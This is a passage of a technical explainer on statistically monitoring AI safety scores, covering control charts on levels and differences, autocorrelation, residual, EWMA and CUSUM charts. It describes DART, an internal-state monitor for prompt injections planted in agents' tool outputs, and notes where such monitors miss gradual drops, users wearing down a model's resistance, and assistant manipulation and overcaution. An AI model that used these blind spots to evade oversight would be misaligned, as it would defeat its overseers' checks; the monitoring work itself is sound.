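The advantage of using differences can be large. With σ = 0.5 and τ = 1.5, a 3-standard-deviation limit on levels is 4.74 points below the common mean, while the limit on differences is still a drop of 2.12 points. A sudden drop of 2.5 points has an 8% chance of raising an alarm on levels and a 70% chance on differences. Checking more scores after the drop helps the level rule less than it did for a daily series, because a conversation that started high stays high relative to the common mean.

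Differences, like levels, need a baseline for each turn number. If the average score falls from 9.5 to 8.5 between two turns, the operator should subtract the expected difference of −1 before applying the limit. Once a conversation has several normal scores, comparing a new score with their average is more reliable than comparing it with the latest one. The difference between a new score and the average of n earlier scores has a variance of σ²(1 + 1/n), which is 1.25σ² for n = 4, compared with 2σ² when only the latest score is used.

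An experiment on AI agents (language models that act through software tools) supports using differences in this setting. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called DART that reads the agent's internal state, a long list of numbers computed at one layer of the model. They found a direction in the space of these states that separates attacked runs from clean ones. Each time the agent received new text, they could score either the state or the change in the state by how far it pointed in that direction.

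AgentDojo is a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent's tools return. Averaged over six models, the AUROC on this benchmark was 0.925 for the score based on changes and 0.884 for the score based on states. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Using changes instead of states helped Mistral-Small-24B most, raising its AUROC from 0.765 to 0.847. It did not help Qwen3-14B, which was already at 0.96. Some of the gain came from more reliable fitting, because the procedure sometimes chose a poor layer of the model when it worked with states.

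Wang and colleagues attribute the result to cancellation. Part of the internal state depends on context length, whether or not there is an attack, and subtraction removes that part. A planted instruction also arrives in a single piece of text, so its whole effect falls into one difference, and one chance to detect it is enough.

For harm that builds up over several turns, DART sums the changes, which gives the distance between the current state and the starting one. The deployed monitor is therefore a level rule that takes its baseline from the start of the run. Harmless steps did not average exactly zero along the chosen direction. These offsets were small in single differences but accumulated in the sum. In a diagnostic test on two models, the running total peaked at the first piece of text in every harmful run, before the attack arrived. On ASEval, a benchmark that hides a few harmful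 instructions in ordinary runs, the uncorrected monitor caught 7–40% of attacks, depending on the model. After Wang and colleagues removed the average harmless change and the main directions of harmless variation, it caught 60–85%.

The experiment did not test safety scores. When the researchers put a harmless instruction in the same wrapper as an attack, the monitor flagged it 98% of the time, against 100% for malicious instructions, so it mainly detects inserted instructions, whether or not they are malicious. On a benchmark where the unsafe act was the agent's own decision, the monitor's AUROC was at most 0.71. The experiment is good evidence that differencing works when an abrupt outside event hits a system with a shifting baseline, but only indirect evidence about a chatbot whose replies get worse.

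### The same rule in psychotherapy and clinical laboratories

Two other fields have used limits on the difference between two measurements for decades. In psychotherapy research, the reliable change index tests whether a client's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's own error. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, define it as

RC = (x₂ − x₁) / S(diff),

where x₁ and x₂ are the scores before and after treatment, and count a change as reliable if RC is above 1.96. Wiedemann, Thew and colleagues (2020), in *suddengains*, write out the denominator:

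S(diff) = √(2 × SE²), with SE = s₁√(1 − r),

where s₁ is the standard deviation of scores in a comparison group and r is the questionnaire's test-retest reliability. In the example that Jacobson and Truax give, s₁ is 7.5 and r is 0.80, so S(diff) is 4.74. A client who moves from 32.5 to 47.5 has an index of 3.16 and counts as changed.

The index has the same factor of √2 as the limit for successive differences, but its SE covers only measurement error. For safety scores, this is the judge's noise and leaves out the real variation between replies. In the earlier example of scoring replies twice, where the noise was 0.6 points and the total standard deviation was 1.0, any difference over 1.66 points would count as reliable. If successive scores are independent and normal, 24% of pairs differ by that much when nothing has changed, and half of those differences are drops. A reliable difference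 therefore means that two replies probably deserve different scores, but it is much weaker evidence that the system has got worse.

Therapy researchers had a similar difficulty when they began looking for sudden gains, which are large improvements from one session to the next. Wiedemann and colleagues describe the usual criteria. On a depression scale, where lower is better, the score must fall by more than a fixed cutoff, which many studies base on the reliable change index, and by at least 25% of its previous value. The average of three sessions before the fall must also exceed the average of three sessions after it by 2.776 times their pooled standard deviation. This last condition guards against one-off scores but requires waiting for later sessions. Critics have still found sudden gains in simulated data. Reversing the criteria to look for sudden losses would suit a daily safety score,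 but many conversations end before they have the six scores needed.

Clinical laboratories use the delta check, which compares a patient's test result with the same patient's previous one. Ladenson (1975), in *Patients as their own controls*, described a computerised version in a 1,200-bed hospital, where it revealed that staff were misidentifying specimens. A swapped blood sample is an ideal target for a difference rule, because it produces an abrupt change and patients' normal levels differ. Hong, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, give a limit for the percentage change:

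RCV = k × √2 × √(CVa² + CVi²),

where CVa is the imprecision of the laboratory's measurements, CVi is the normal variation within one person (both in percent), and k is 1.96 for a 95% limit or 2.58 for a 99% limit. Unlike the reliable change index, this formula includes real variation as well as measurement error.

Even with both terms, the limit gave far more alerts than its nominal rate. When Hong and colleagues applied the 99% limit to 491,699 pairs of results from hospital inpatients, it flagged between 2.4% of pairs (for chloride) and 35.3% (for glucose), compared with the 1% expected from normal variation alone. Inpatients are ill and under treatment, so many of these changes were probably real. A limit set during a quiet test period could also exceed its nominal alert rate once real users bring new topics.

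Excluding pairs in which both results were in the normal range cut the cholesterol alerts from 13.2% to 2.3%, though the glucose alerts hardly changed. The equivalent for safety scores is to flag a drop only when the new score is also low, which would remove many alarms that follow an unusually high score. Instead of using the formula, Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, set the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the observed differences. This method doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed, but by construction about 5% of ordinary pairs fall below the lower limit.

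Laboratories can also use the index of individuality to judge when the previous result is worth using. *Post-analytical laboratory work* defines it as the variation within a person divided by the variation between people, which corresponds to σ/τ for conversations. The Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (2025) advise delta checks only for frequently ordered tests with a low index. An operator can calculate the same ratio from reference conversations before choosing between levels and differences.

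Reviewing the alerts takes work even when the method suits the problem. In *An evaluation of the detection capacity of a computer-assisted real-time delta check* (1979), the reviewer went through 1,403 alerts from one month. The patient's condition explained all but 55 of them, and 23 were laboratory errors, or one for every 61 alerts.

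## Measuring autocorrelation and correcting the limits

Most of the limits worked out so far are right only if successive scores are independent. Inside a conversation they usually aren't, because each reply depends on the text before it. The autocorrelation ρ, the correlation between a score and the one before it, measures this dependence. Low scores come in runs when ρ is positive, and high and low scores tend to alternate when it is negative. An operator needs an estimate of ρ before trusting a limit on levels or differences.

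### Estimating ρ from short conversations

For one conversation of n turns, the usual estimate is

r₁ = Σ (s(t) − s̄)(s(t−1) − s̄) / Σ (s(t) − s̄)²,

where s̄ is the conversation's own mean. The upper sum runs over the n − 1 neighbouring pairs and the lower sum over all n scores. If average scores change with the turn number, the operator should subtract each turn's baseline first. Otherwise a decline that all conversations share will look like autocorrelation.

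In a short conversation, r₁ tends to be too low. The deviations from s̄ have to add up to zero, so one high score forces the others to be lower on average. For independent scores, the average of r₁ is exactly −1/n, or −0.17 with six turns. For an AR(1) series, in which each deviation from the mean is ρ times the previous deviation plus fresh noise, a standard approximation is

average of r₁ ≈ ρ − (1 + 4ρ)/n.

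If the true autocorrelation ρ is 0.5, the estimate r₁ averages about 0.44 with 50 turns, 0.35 with 20 and roughly zero with six. Random error adds to this bias. With six independent scores, r₁ has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so a single short conversation gives almost no information about ρ.

Changing the estimator does not solve this. Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015), in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, compared r₁ with several alternatives, including maximum likelihood and Bayesian methods, on simulated series of 10 to 100 observations. All of them performed poorly with 10 observations.

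Combining many conversations works better. Averaging r₁ over hundreds of them removes most of the random error but leaves the bias, which needs a separate correction. Sørbye (2021) provides corrected estimators based on the relationship between true and estimated values. For a rough correction by hand, an operator can solve the approximation above for ρ:

ρ ≈ (n r̄ + 1)/(n − 4),

where r̄ is the average of r₁ over conversations of n turns. If 20-turn conversations average 0.35, the corrected value is (7 + 1)/16 = 0.5. With six turns the divisor is only 2, so a small error in r̄ becomes a large error in ρ.

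A multilevel model is more systematic because it jointly estimates the average ρ and how much ρ varies between conversations. Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2016) tested such models in *Comparison of Estimation Procedures for Multilevel AR(1) Models*, using simulated groups of 10 or 25 people with 10 or 25 observations each. Estimates of the average ρ were less biased when the model let ρ vary randomly between people.

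Subtracting the mean of all conversations, instead of each conversation's own mean, avoids the downward bias but can create a larger upward error. In the earlier example where each conversation had its own normal level, those levels had a standard deviation of τ = 1.5, and scores varied around them with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5. Measured from the common mean, successive scores in a conversation have a correlation of τ²/(τ² + σ²) = 0.9, even if the scores are independent within each conversation.

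### How much information correlated scores carry

The mean of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. For a long AR(1) series the variance is larger by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), because neighbouring deviations partly repeat each other. The effective sample size is the number of independent scores that would give the same precision:

n(eff) = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

At ρ = 0.5 the effective sample size is a third of n, and at ρ = 0.8 it is a ninth. An operator who estimates μ from 30 reference days with ρ = 0.5 therefore has the equivalent of about 10 independent days. In the running example, with σ = 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.16 points, compared with 0.09 if the 30 days were independent.

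The formula is inaccurate for short conversations. With six turns and ρ = 0.8, it gives an effective sample size of 0.67, which is less than one observation. The exact calculation, which counts each pair of turns separately, gives 1.5.

### Schessl's measurements on 202 conversations

The largest set of measurements of ρ in conversations with language models comes from Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*. It covers 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini or Claude, with 11,639 turn pairs (a user's message and the reply). The conversations had between 11 and 507 turn pairs, with a median of about 36. Schessl computed 66 metrics for each turn pair, many of them from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The average ρ ranged from 0.057 to 0.928, depending mainly on how much of the past each metric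 contained:

| Type of metric | Average ρ | Effective sample size out of 11,639 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between successive embeddings | 0.057 | 10,394 |
| Vocabulary and sentence structure | 0.50 | 3,880 |
| Averages over the last 20 turns | 0.910 | 549 |
| Running totals | 0.928 | 435 |

Schessl then asked how many statistical findings depend on the assumption that turns are independent. Claude Opus 4.6 had labelled each turn pair for manipulative behaviour by the assistant and for two other properties. The usual test, corrected for the number of tests, found 81 significant associations between a metric and a label. Schessl then applied two stricter tests to these associations. One repeated the usual test with the effective sample size in place of n. The other was a block bootstrap, which resampled whole conversations with replacement 2,000 times and recalculated the association each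 time, keeping the autocorrelation within each conversation intact. Only 47 of the 81 associations passed both tests, a loss of 42%.

In the paper's worked example, a correlation of 0.15 over 200 turn pairs has a p-value of 0.034, which is significant at the usual 5% level. If ρ is 0.8, the effective sample size is 22 and the p-value rises to 0.51.

To check the correction, Schessl repeated the analysis on 50 held-out conversations. Of the associations that had passed the stricter tests in the other 152 conversations, 57% (25 of 44) were significant again in the same direction, compared with 30% (9 of 30) of those that had passed only the usual test. This gives the correction some support, but associations that pass any stricter test also tend to be stronger, and stronger associations replicate more often.

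The 42% figure comes from five users writing in one language. Schessl does not present it as universal, and the rate may be higher or lower in other collections of conversations.

There is also a problem with the formula. The effective sample size above applies to a mean. For the correlation between two AR(1) series, the equivalent approximation uses the product of their autocorrelations:

n(1 − ρₓρᵧ)/(1 + ρₓρᵧ).

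Schessl uses only the metric's ρ, which assumes that the labels hardly ever change within a conversation. If the metric and the labels both have ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 60% of n, but Schessl's method gives 33%. Schessl also claims that the usual test would give about 70% false positives if the real labels were replaced with random ones drawn independently for each turn. The labels' autocorrelation, ρᵧ, would then be zero, so the usual test would keep its nominal 5% rate. Some of the 34 associations that failed may therefore be real.

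Autocorrelation also did not predict which associations would lose significance. For the manipulation label, 9 of 20 associations (45%) lost significance in metric families with an average ρ of 0.21 or less, compared with 8 of 24 (33%) in families with an average of 0.35 or more. All three associations for averages over the last 20 turns remained significant because their effects were large enough to be detected with a small effective sample.

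The 66 metrics do not include scores from a standard safety classifier, which is the study's main gap for someone building a safety monitor. Schessl gives a range of 0.3 to 0.6 for Llama Guard, which labels messages as safe or unsafe, but predicted this from the classifier's design rather than measuring it. The study also has a single author, and its labels come from one language model, although a computational linguist reviewed a sample of them. It gives good reason to measure ρ directly rather than reuse a value from the study.

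The statistical problem is well established, but researchers who work with language models often ignore it. Schessl surveyed about 30 papers that pool scores from many turns and found that 26 did not correct for dependence. *Large Language Model Research Requires Accounting for Correlated Responses* describes a related error in a medical study that gave a model the same prompts repeatedly. The study ignored the correlation between the responses, which led to misleading claims of statistical significance.

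### A smoothed score looks more convincing than it is

Smoothing a series raises its autocorrelation. Schessl applied an exponentially weighted moving average, with a weight of 0.3 on the newest value, to a metric with ρ = 0.06. This raised the metric's correlation with the manipulation label from 0.08 to 0.16, but it also raised ρ to 0.70. Most of the increase in ρ comes from the smoothing itself, since independent values smoothed with that weight have ρ = 0.7.

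The effective sample size fell from 10,394 to 2,033. The 95% confidence interval for the smoothed correlation is 0.118 to 0.202 with the correction and 0.142 to 0.178 without it, which is less than half as wide. Dividing each correlation by its approximate standard error, 1/√n(eff), gives about 8 for the raw metric and 7 for the smoothed one, so the smoothed correlation is larger but no stronger as evidence. An operator who charts a smoothed safety score needs limits that allow for the smoothing.

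### What autocorrelation does to the limits

The AR(1) model makes it possible to calculate how far the limits are off. It can be written as

s(t) − μ = ρ(s(t−1) − μ) + e(t),

where the e(t) are independent with mean zero. For the scores to keep a standard deviation of σ, each e(t) must have variance σ²(1 − ρ²). Two successive scores each have variance σ², and their covariance is ρσ², so the variance of the successive difference is

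Var d(t) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0 this equals 2σ², the earlier result. At ρ = 0.8 it is 0.4σ², because a high score usually follows another high one.

This matters first for charts of levels. Many charts take their estimate of σ from the average moving range, as *Design Strategies for Individual and Moving Range Control Charts* recommends. The moving range shrinks together with the spread of d. Dividing its average by 1.128 then estimates not σ but

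σ√(1 − ρ),

a result that Zalewski, in *Methods for Monitoring Process Control and Capability in the Presence of Autocorrelation*, credits to Maragah and Woodall. What looks like a 3σ limit is really at 3√(1 − ρ)σ. The chance that a normal score falls below it by accident rises from 0.00135 per look to 0.017 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.09 at ρ = 0.8.

In the running example with ρ = 0.8, the lower limit moves from 6.5 to 7.33, so the chart would flag about 33 ordinary days a year instead of one every two years. Because low scores come in runs, these days would form about 15 episodes averaging about two days each, and an operator could easily mistake each one for a real drop in safety.

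Autocorrelation has the opposite effect on a difference rule with the limit c = 3√2σ, which assumes independence. If σ is the true standard deviation of the scores, this limit is too strict. The differences have a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ))σ, so at ρ = 0.8 the limit is 6.7 of their standard deviations below zero. The rule will almost never give a false alarm, but it will also miss most real drops. A sudden 3σ drop triggers it with probability 0.19 when scores are independent, 0.11 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.02 at ρ = 0.8.

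| ρ | Limit on levels from moving ranges | False alarms per look, levels | False alarms per look, differences with limit 3√2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 3.55σ | 0.0002 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 3σ | 0.00135 | 0.00135 |
| 0.5 | 2.12σ | 0.017 | 0.00001 |
| 0.8 | 1.34σ | 0.09 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

The difference rule can be corrected by setting its limit from the observed spread of d during the reference period. The limit is then 3√(2(1 − ρ))σ, which returns the false alarm rate at a single look to 0.00135 for normal scores, whatever ρ is. The operator does not need to know ρ. Any limit, whether on differences or levels, should therefore be set from the observed spread of the quantity it applies to.

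Comparing the two estimates of σ gives a quick check for autocorrelation, since

1 − (moving-range estimate / ordinary standard deviation)²

is roughly equal to ρ. The check cannot tell autocorrelation from drift, though. In the earlier example of a chatbot whose mean slid from 9.0 to 7.0 over 30 days, the two estimates were 0.50 and 0.79. The formula gives 0.6, even though the scores around the slide were independent. With drift, the moving-range estimate is the better measure of day-to-day variation; with stable autocorrelation, it makes the limits on levels too narrow. In 30 days of scores the two can look much the same, so the operator may need to look for a cause, such as a gradual change in the users.

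### Two ways for a drop to enter a correlated series

With the repaired limit, the difference rule can detect one kind of drop very well and another hardly at all. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the mean falls by 3σ. The repaired limit is 1.90σ, or 0.95 points in the running example.

The fall may appear in the scores all at once. A new model version that scores 1.5 points lower on every reply would have this effect. The first difference after the change then has a mean of −3σ and a standard deviation of 0.63σ, so the chance of an alarm is

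Φ(3/0.632 − 3) = Φ(1.74) ≈ 0.96.

A chart of levels with a correct 3σ limit has only a 0.50 chance of flagging the same drop at the first look. In general, when ρ is above 0.5, the difference is more likely than the level to cross its limit at the first look after a sudden step. For conversations with different normal levels, ρ is τ²/(τ² + σ²), which is above 0.5 when τ is larger than σ, so this is the same condition as the earlier one.

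Alternatively, the drop may work through the series' own memory. If each reply takes its tone from the replies before it, a new influence on the model affects the score a little at a time. In the AR(1) model, this means that the fresh noise e(t) has a mean of −(1 − ρ) × 3σ instead of zero. The mean score falls by 0.6σ at the first look and by 1.08σ in total at the second. It approaches the full 3σ only gradually, with 2.68σ gone by the tenth look. The chance of an alarm from the first difference is

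Φ(0.6/0.632 − 3) = Φ(−2.05) ≈ 0.02.

The later differences are even smaller, and the chance of at least one alarm in the first ten looks is only about 6%. By the tenth look, the chart of levels has a 37% chance of flagging each new score.

Both drops end up the same size, so knowing ρ and the size of the drop is not enough to predict whether a rule will catch it. *Assignable causes and autocorrelation* (2002) makes a similar point about industrial systems with inertia, where whether a chart of the observations works depends on how the inertia relates to the size of the disturbance in the system's input. In a chat service, a software release is likely to cause a sudden drop. A user who slowly wears down a model's resistance is more likely to cause a gradual drop, though nobody appears to have tested how well AR(1) models fit such conversations.

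These calculations qualify Schessl's advice to prefer differences over levels. Taking differences reduced ρ from 0.93 to 0.12 for the strongest running total in the study. This helps when testing whether a score changes at the turns where users apply pressure, because nearly independent differences carry more information per turn. It helps much less when monitoring for lasting drops, because the difference rule has only one real chance to catch each drop. For a sudden drop of 1σ at ρ = 0.8, the probability of catching it at that point is 8%.

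### Results from industry

Maragah and Woodall (1992), in *The effect of autocorrelation on the retrospective X-chart*, simulated small samples of correlated measurements and set limits from their moving ranges. Positive autocorrelation increased the number of false alarms, while negative autocorrelation made the limits unnecessarily wide, so the chart could miss significant shifts.

According to the formula for the limits, a nominal 3σ limit based on moving ranges is actually at 3.55σ when ρ = −0.4. This makes false alarms seven times rarer, but it also lowers the chance of flagging a 3σ drop at any one look from 50% to 29%.

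Pouw and Holler (2022) found negative autocorrelation in the timing of human telephone calls, where the gaps between speakers' turns alternate between long and short more than chance would produce. They suggest that the two speakers adjust to each other. A safety score could also alternate if a model becomes overcautious after a risky reply and then becomes less cautious again, which is another reason to estimate ρ instead of assuming it is positive.

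More frequent measurement tends to raise ρ, or at least reveal it. SAS's *Autocorrelation in Process Data* reports that autocorrelation became an issue for parts manufacturers when automated data collection let them sample more often. Operators who move from one safety score a day to one per turn can expect the same problem. In a SigmaXL software demonstration, the limits of a standard chart flag 17 points in a classic series of chemical concentrations.

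Alwan and Roberts (1988) proposed fitting a time-series model and charting its prediction errors. In *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation*, Wardell, Moskowitz and Plante (1992) compared charts of this kind with traditional ones by average run length, using series in which both past values and past noise influence the next value. The Alwan and Roberts charts did best in most cases where the mean shifted by more than two standard deviations. The exponentially weighted moving average chart detected shifts well over a wide range of correlations. The ordinary chart of single observations was rarely the fastest.

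In his dissertation, *Statistical process control of correlated discrete manufacturing processes*, Wardell concludes that no chart is best in all cases and suggests using the moving average chart where fitting a time-series model would be too difficult or expensive.

### Wider limits

The simplest remedy is to keep charting levels and replace the moving-range estimate with the long-run standard deviation of the scores. This restores a false alarm rate of 0.00135 per look, but the remaining alarms still come in clusters. The operator can keep the same chart and explain it as before.

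Correcting the limits slows detection. With ρ = 0.8, the limit moves from 1.34σ back to 3σ, so the chance of flagging a score after a 1σ drop falls from 37% to 2.3%. Most of the lost flags were not useful, since the narrow limit also flagged 9% of ordinary scores.

Estimating the long-run standard deviation also requires a long reference period. With 30 days at ρ = 0.8, the scores may stay on one side of the true mean for much of the month, so their spread around their own average is too small. The ordinary standard deviation is at least 12% too low on average. With 100 days, the estimate of the mean is still only about as precise as one from 11 independent days. Zalewski also accounts for the clustering by calculating limits that give a chosen average run length for a known time-series model. In practice, the model has to be estimated from the same limited data.

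### Charts of residuals

An operator who has an estimate of ρ can subtract the predictable part of each score and chart the remainder, called the residual:

u(t) = s(t) − μ − ρ(s(t−1) − μ).

If the AR(1) model is right, the residuals are independent with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ²), and a limit three standard deviations below zero has the usual false alarm rate and average run length. Setting ρ to 1 in the residual formula removes μ and gives the successive difference. With a smaller ρ, part of a lasting drop stays in the residuals.

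After a sudden drop of δσ, the first residual falls by the full δσ, because the previous score came before the drop. From the second look on, the prediction has partly adapted, so each residual is lower by only (1 − ρ)δσ. The chances of an alarm after a 3σ drop at ρ = 0.8 are as follows, with all limits set for a false alarm rate of 0.00135 per look.

| Chart | Sudden step, first look | Sudden step, each later look | Drop through memory, first look | Drop through memory, tenth look |
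|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.37 |
| Differences | 0.96 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Residuals | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The residual chart detects a drop about as well as the difference rule at the first look and better at later looks, but a drop it misses at first takes another 44 looks on average to detect. Zalewski calls this a window of opportunity that closes once the model has adjusted to the change. Vanhatalo et al. (2015) also note that the residual chart is more likely to detect a shift at the first point after it.

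The residual chart can be worse at detecting small drops than the chart of levels it replaces. At ρ = 0.5, a sudden 1σ drop has a 3% chance of triggering an alarm at the first look and 0.8% at each later one, so the mean delay is about 127 looks. The chart of levels would flag 2.3% of scores while the drop lasts. Zhang (1997) developed a general measure of how well residual charts detect shifts in *Detection capability of residual control chart for stationary process data*, and Zhang (1999) notes that they sometimes detect shifts less well than a plain chart or a moving average chart.

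The other drawback is sensitivity to a wrong model. *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods for Autocorrelated Data* raises this as a practical concern about methods of this kind in general. If an operator uses ρ = 0.8 when the true value is 0.5, the assumed standard deviation of the residuals is 0.60σ but the actual one is 0.92σ, so the false alarm rate rises from 0.00135 to 0.025. The reverse mistake makes alarms far too rare. Setting the limit from the observed spread of the residuals instead of the formula corrects the false alarm rate at a single look in both cases, but the residuals remain correlated.

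A six-turn conversation is too short to estimate ρ from, and a value pooled from other conversations may not suit it. *Reexamining an old story* shows that the small-sample bias in ρ also distorts the model's intercept, which determines the mean the model predicts. The residual chart is better suited to a daily series with several hundred days of history.

*SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries* describes a variant that uses a moving average as the centre line, with limits that move with it, so the operator does not have to fit a full time-series model. The centre line will also follow a slow decline in the scores, and the method includes additional tests to improve detection.

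### Spacing out the scores

Scores further apart are less correlated. In an AR(1) series, the correlation between scores k looks apart is ρᵏ. At ρ = 0.5, keeping every third score reduces the correlation between consecutive kept scores to 0.125. At ρ = 0.8, reducing it to 0.11 requires keeping only every tenth score. Quality America's *when to use an autocorrelation chart* recommends sampling at longer intervals when the autocorrelation is significant only between observations that are close together.

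Spacing out the scores may be acceptable for a daily series. With ρ = 0.8, a weekly score has a correlation of 0.21 with the previous one, and limits based on moving ranges would give a false alarm rate of 0.004 per look. But a drop on the day after a weekly score would go undetected for six days. Spacing is rarely practical within a conversation, because keeping every tenth turn leaves only one score from a ten-turn conversation and may skip the turn that mattered.

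Operators can sometimes remove the source of the autocorrelation, which Woodall and Faltin advise trying first, according to SigmaXL. If a judge model receives its own earlier scores when it grades a reply, leaving them out may remove some of the correlation without discarding any data. Correlation from the conversation itself will remain.

### Averaging by conversation

To monitor the whole service rather than a single exchange, an operator can reduce each conversation to one score, such as its mean or its lowest turn, and treat conversations as the unit of analysis. The operator then doesn't need to model the correlation between turns, because the variation between conversation scores already includes its effect. Schessl similarly advises always grouping turns by conversation in statistical tests.

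Suppose a service has 1,000 conversations a day of ten turns each, with ρ = 0.8 within a conversation and the same normal level in all of them. If an operator treats the 10,000 turns as independent, the calculated standard error of the daily mean is 0.010σ. The true value is 0.023σ, so a limit based on the smaller value would be less than half as far from the mean as it should be. Calculating the standard error from the 1,000 conversation means gives the right value without estimating ρ. If conversations also differ in their normal level, the true standard error is larger, and this method accounts for that too.

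Averaging discards when in a conversation the score fell, and it delays any alarm until the conversation ends. It also leaves any dependence between conversations. The same person may return several times a day, and a news event may bring the same topic to thousands of users for a week. An operator should therefore estimate ρ again for the daily series. For alarms during a conversation, an operator can instead set the threshold without an AR(1) model by using complete reference conversations, whose scores already contain the normal correlation.

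## Accumulating small drops with EWMA and CUSUM charts

The 3σ chart takes 44 days on average to signal a lasting drop of one standard deviation. Yet seven slightly low scores in a row can be strong evidence of a drop, even if none is unusual alone. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) and exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) charts accumulate this evidence. Both need a baseline, and their standard limits assume independent scores.

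### The CUSUM chart

To look for drops, the operator keeps a running total that starts at C(0) = 0:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + μ − K − s(t)),

and raises an alarm when C(t) reaches H. The allowance K and the limit H are both in points. With K = 0.25 and H = 2.5 in the running example, a score below 7.75 raises the total and a score above 7.75 lowers it. If the total would become negative, it returns to zero.

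On normal days, μ − K − s(t) averages −0.25, so the total stays close to zero. If the mean falls to 7.5, the average becomes +0.25 and the total climbs. Without the reset at zero, 100 normal days would take the total to about −25, and it would then take another 100 days at 7.5 to return to zero.

The usual choice of K is half the drop that the operator wants to detect quickly. This follows from comparing how well two explanations fit a score. Suppose the mean is either μ or μ − δσ. For a normal score s, the logarithm of its probability density under the lower mean divided by its density under the higher one is

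(δ/σ) × (μ − δσ/2 − s).

When K = δσ/2, each step of the CUSUM is this log-likelihood ratio divided by the constant δ/σ. The total therefore measures how much better a drop explains the recent scores than no drop does.

### The EWMA chart

The EWMA chart starts at z(0) = μ and replaces each score with a weighted average of that score and the previous average:

z(t) = λs(t) + (1−λ)z(t−1).

With λ = 0.2, the newest score has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the three newest together about half. The chart raises an alarm when z(t) falls below

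μ − Lσ√( λ/(2−λ) × [1 − (1−λ)^(2t)] ).

The part after L is the standard deviation of z(t) when scores are independent. It grows over the first few days and settles at σ/3 for λ = 0.2. In the running example with L = 3, the limit therefore falls from 7.70 on the first day to 7.50.

Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary chart of levels. Smaller values average over more days and are better for detecting smaller drops. The EWMA has no reset, so a run of good scores before a drop can slightly delay the alarm. If the mean falls to 7.0 while z is at 8.3, the average path of z crosses 7.5 on the fifth day. It would cross on the fourth day if z started at 8.0.

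### One series under four rules

Suppose the chatbot's daily scores begin to fall on the third day. The calculations below use μ = 8.0 and σ = 0.5.

| Day | Score s(t) | Difference d(t) | CUSUM C(t) | EWMA z(t) | EWMA limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | – | 0 | 8.040 | 7.70 |
| 2 | 7.9 | −0.3 | 0 | 8.012 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 7.4 | −0.5 | 0.35 | 7.890 | 7.57 |
| 4 | 7.6 | +0.2 | 0.50 | 7.832 | 7.54 |
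| 5 | 7.3 | −0.3 | 0.95 | 7.725 | 7.53 |
| 6 | 7.5 | +0.2 | 1.20 | 7.680 | 7.52 |
| 7 | 7.1 | −0.4 | 1.85 | 7.564 | 7.51 |
| 8 | 7.6 | +0.5 | 2.00 | 7.571 | 7.51 |
| 9 | 7.2 | −0.4 | **2.55** | **7.497** | 7.50 |
| 10 | 7.4 | +0.2 | 2.90 | 7.478 | 7.50 |

The CUSUM and the EWMA both raise an alarm on the ninth day. The chart of levels never does, because the lowest score is 7.1, which is above the chart's limit of 6.5. The difference rule doesn't raise one either, because the largest fall is 0.5 points, far below the rule's limit of 2.12.

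From the third day on, the scores average 7.39, about 1.2σ below the baseline. They vary much less than scores with σ = 0.5 usually would, which makes the table easy to follow. With realistic noise, either chart could signal several days earlier or later.

The CUSUM also estimates the size of the drop. The total rose to 2.55 over seven days, or 0.36 a day, and adding back K gives a drop of 0.61 points. The day the total last stood at zero is a rough date for the change. Both estimates can be wrong if noise had already raised the total before the change. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example of an upward shift in which the total had been above zero for six observations before the mean moved, so the formula put the new mean at 55.2 when it was really 56.6.

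### Average run lengths and the choice of limits

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* also gives average run lengths for independent normal scores with known μ and σ. They are for charts that look for shifts in both directions:

| Lasting shift | 3σ chart | CUSUM, K = σ/2, H = 5σ | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 | EWMA, λ = 0.4, L = 2.959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
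| 1σ | 43.89 | 10.38 | 10.36 | 12.71 |
| 2σ | 6.30 | 4.01 | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| 3σ | 2.00 | 2.57 | 2.36 | 1.95 |
| 4σ | 1.19 | 2.01 | 1.85 | 1.39 |

The CUSUM and the EWMA with λ = 0.2 detect a 1σ shift about four times as fast as the 3σ chart and give fewer false alarms. Monitoring only for drops barely changes the delays and cuts false alarms by about half, to one every 931 days for the CUSUM and one every 741 days for the 3σ chart.

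Operators choose H (or L) and K so that the run length is long without a change and short after a change that matters, an approach that SAS describes in its documentation. For a CUSUM that looks only for drops, with K = σ/2, a standard approximation is

days between false alarms ≈ 2(e^b − b − 1)

days to detect a 1σ drop ≈ 2(b − 1),

where b = H/σ + 1.166. Raising H from 5σ to 6σ lengthens the interval between false alarms from about 940 days to 2,570 but adds only two days to the delay. The 3σ chart pays much more for a similar improvement. To make its false alarms 2.7 times rarer, an operator would have to accept a delay of about 90 days instead of 44.

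The exact value of K matters less. With H set for one false alarm every 741 days, K = σ/4 detects a drop of 0.5σ in about 29 days and a drop of 2σ in 5.1 days. K = σ/2 takes 35 days for the smaller drop and 3.7 days for the larger one. For the EWMA, values of λ between 0.05 and 0.3 are commonly recommended.

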